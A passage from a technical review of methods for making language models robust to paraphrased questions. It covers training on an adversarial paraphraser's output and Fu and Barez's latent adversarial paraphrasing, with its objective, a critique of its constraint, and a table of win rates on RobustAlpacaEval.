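None of these methods searches for the paraphrases that cause the most trouble. One alternative is to train on the output of Hallucination-R1, the paraphraser that Yu and colleagues trained to cause failures. After Qwen3-8B was trained this way, the share of SimpleQuestions items it answered correctly in every accepted wording rose by 12.6 points on DeepSeek-V3's rewordings, 12.4 on Qwen2.5-32B's, 10.9 on Hallucination-R1's and 8.3 on Qwen3-8B's own. The gain was no smaller for two of the three paraphrasers not used in training than for Hallucination-R1, so the model hadn't just adapted to Hallucination-R1's style.

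Another approach skips written paraphrases and searches among the model's internal vectors, where gradients are available. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) motivates this approach with a pattern in the RobustAlpacaEval requests. The further the worst phrasing's vector was from the original's, the more the quality of the answer tended to drop, though the correlation was only 0.36.

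Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, adds a vector $\delta$ to the model's internal state at one layer. Write $J_0$ for the loss on the right answer without $\delta$ and $J_\delta$ for the loss with it. Training alternates between two problems:

$$\text{inner: } \max_{\delta} \|\delta\| \;\text{ subject to }\; |J_\delta - J_0| \le \epsilon \qquad\qquad \text{outer: } \min_{\theta} J_\delta$$

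The inner problem moves the vector as far as possible while keeping the loss nearly unchanged. The limit on the loss is meant to preserve meaning, on the assumption that a real paraphrase shouldn't make the right answer much less likely. A multiplier enforces the limit by growing whenever the change in loss exceeds $\epsilon$.

The min-max objective finds the worst case by searching for changes that raise the loss, but the constraint here forbids those changes. A paraphrase that makes the model fail raises the loss by definition, so the method would treat it as a change of meaning. The model instead trains on distant vectors where it still does well, which might make it more stable in general but doesn't train it on its failures.

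Fu and Barez tested their method against the alternatives on RobustAlpacaEval. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the objectives at the start of this section. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 over eleven phrasings of each of 100 requests. Ordinary latent adversarial training (LAT) looks for a vector of limited length that raises the loss.

| Training | Llama-3-8B: worst | Average | Best | Mistral-7B: worst | Average | Best |
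|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44 | 15.39 | 47.24 | 0.01 | 12.62 | 43.62 |
| Paraphrases as data | 1.77 | 13.75 | 39.78 | 1.64 | 12.38 | 44.33 |
| Consistency penalty | 3.09 | 11.64 | 37.76 | 1.00 | 10.50 | 42.85 |
| LAT | 2.04 | 14.98 | 45.23 | 1.38 | 12.06 | 37.32 |
| Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 1.99 | 15.48 | 49.79 | 1.59 | 14.05 | 41.93 |

On Llama, the consistency penalty gave the highest worst score but the lowest average, because it narrowed the range mostly by lowering the high scores. Latent adversarial paraphrasing had the highest average on both models, but it did not have the highest worst score on either, even though it was meant to improve that score.

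The differences are also small compared with the noise. In a separate experiment on the parts of their method, Fu and Barez report a worst score of 4.98 rather than 1.99 for what appears to be the same method on the same model and benchmark. This three-point gap is larger than nearly all the differences between worst scores in the table.

The method trains on no written paraphrases, so GPT-4, which wrote the test paraphrases, was at least an unseen generator. Fu and Barez also further trained two Llama models on human-style preferences, one after ordinary fine-tuning and one after their method. The second model had a much higher average score (31.5 vs. 24.6) and a higher best score (71.2 vs. 61.0), but its worst score was only slightly higher (5.1 vs. 4.8).
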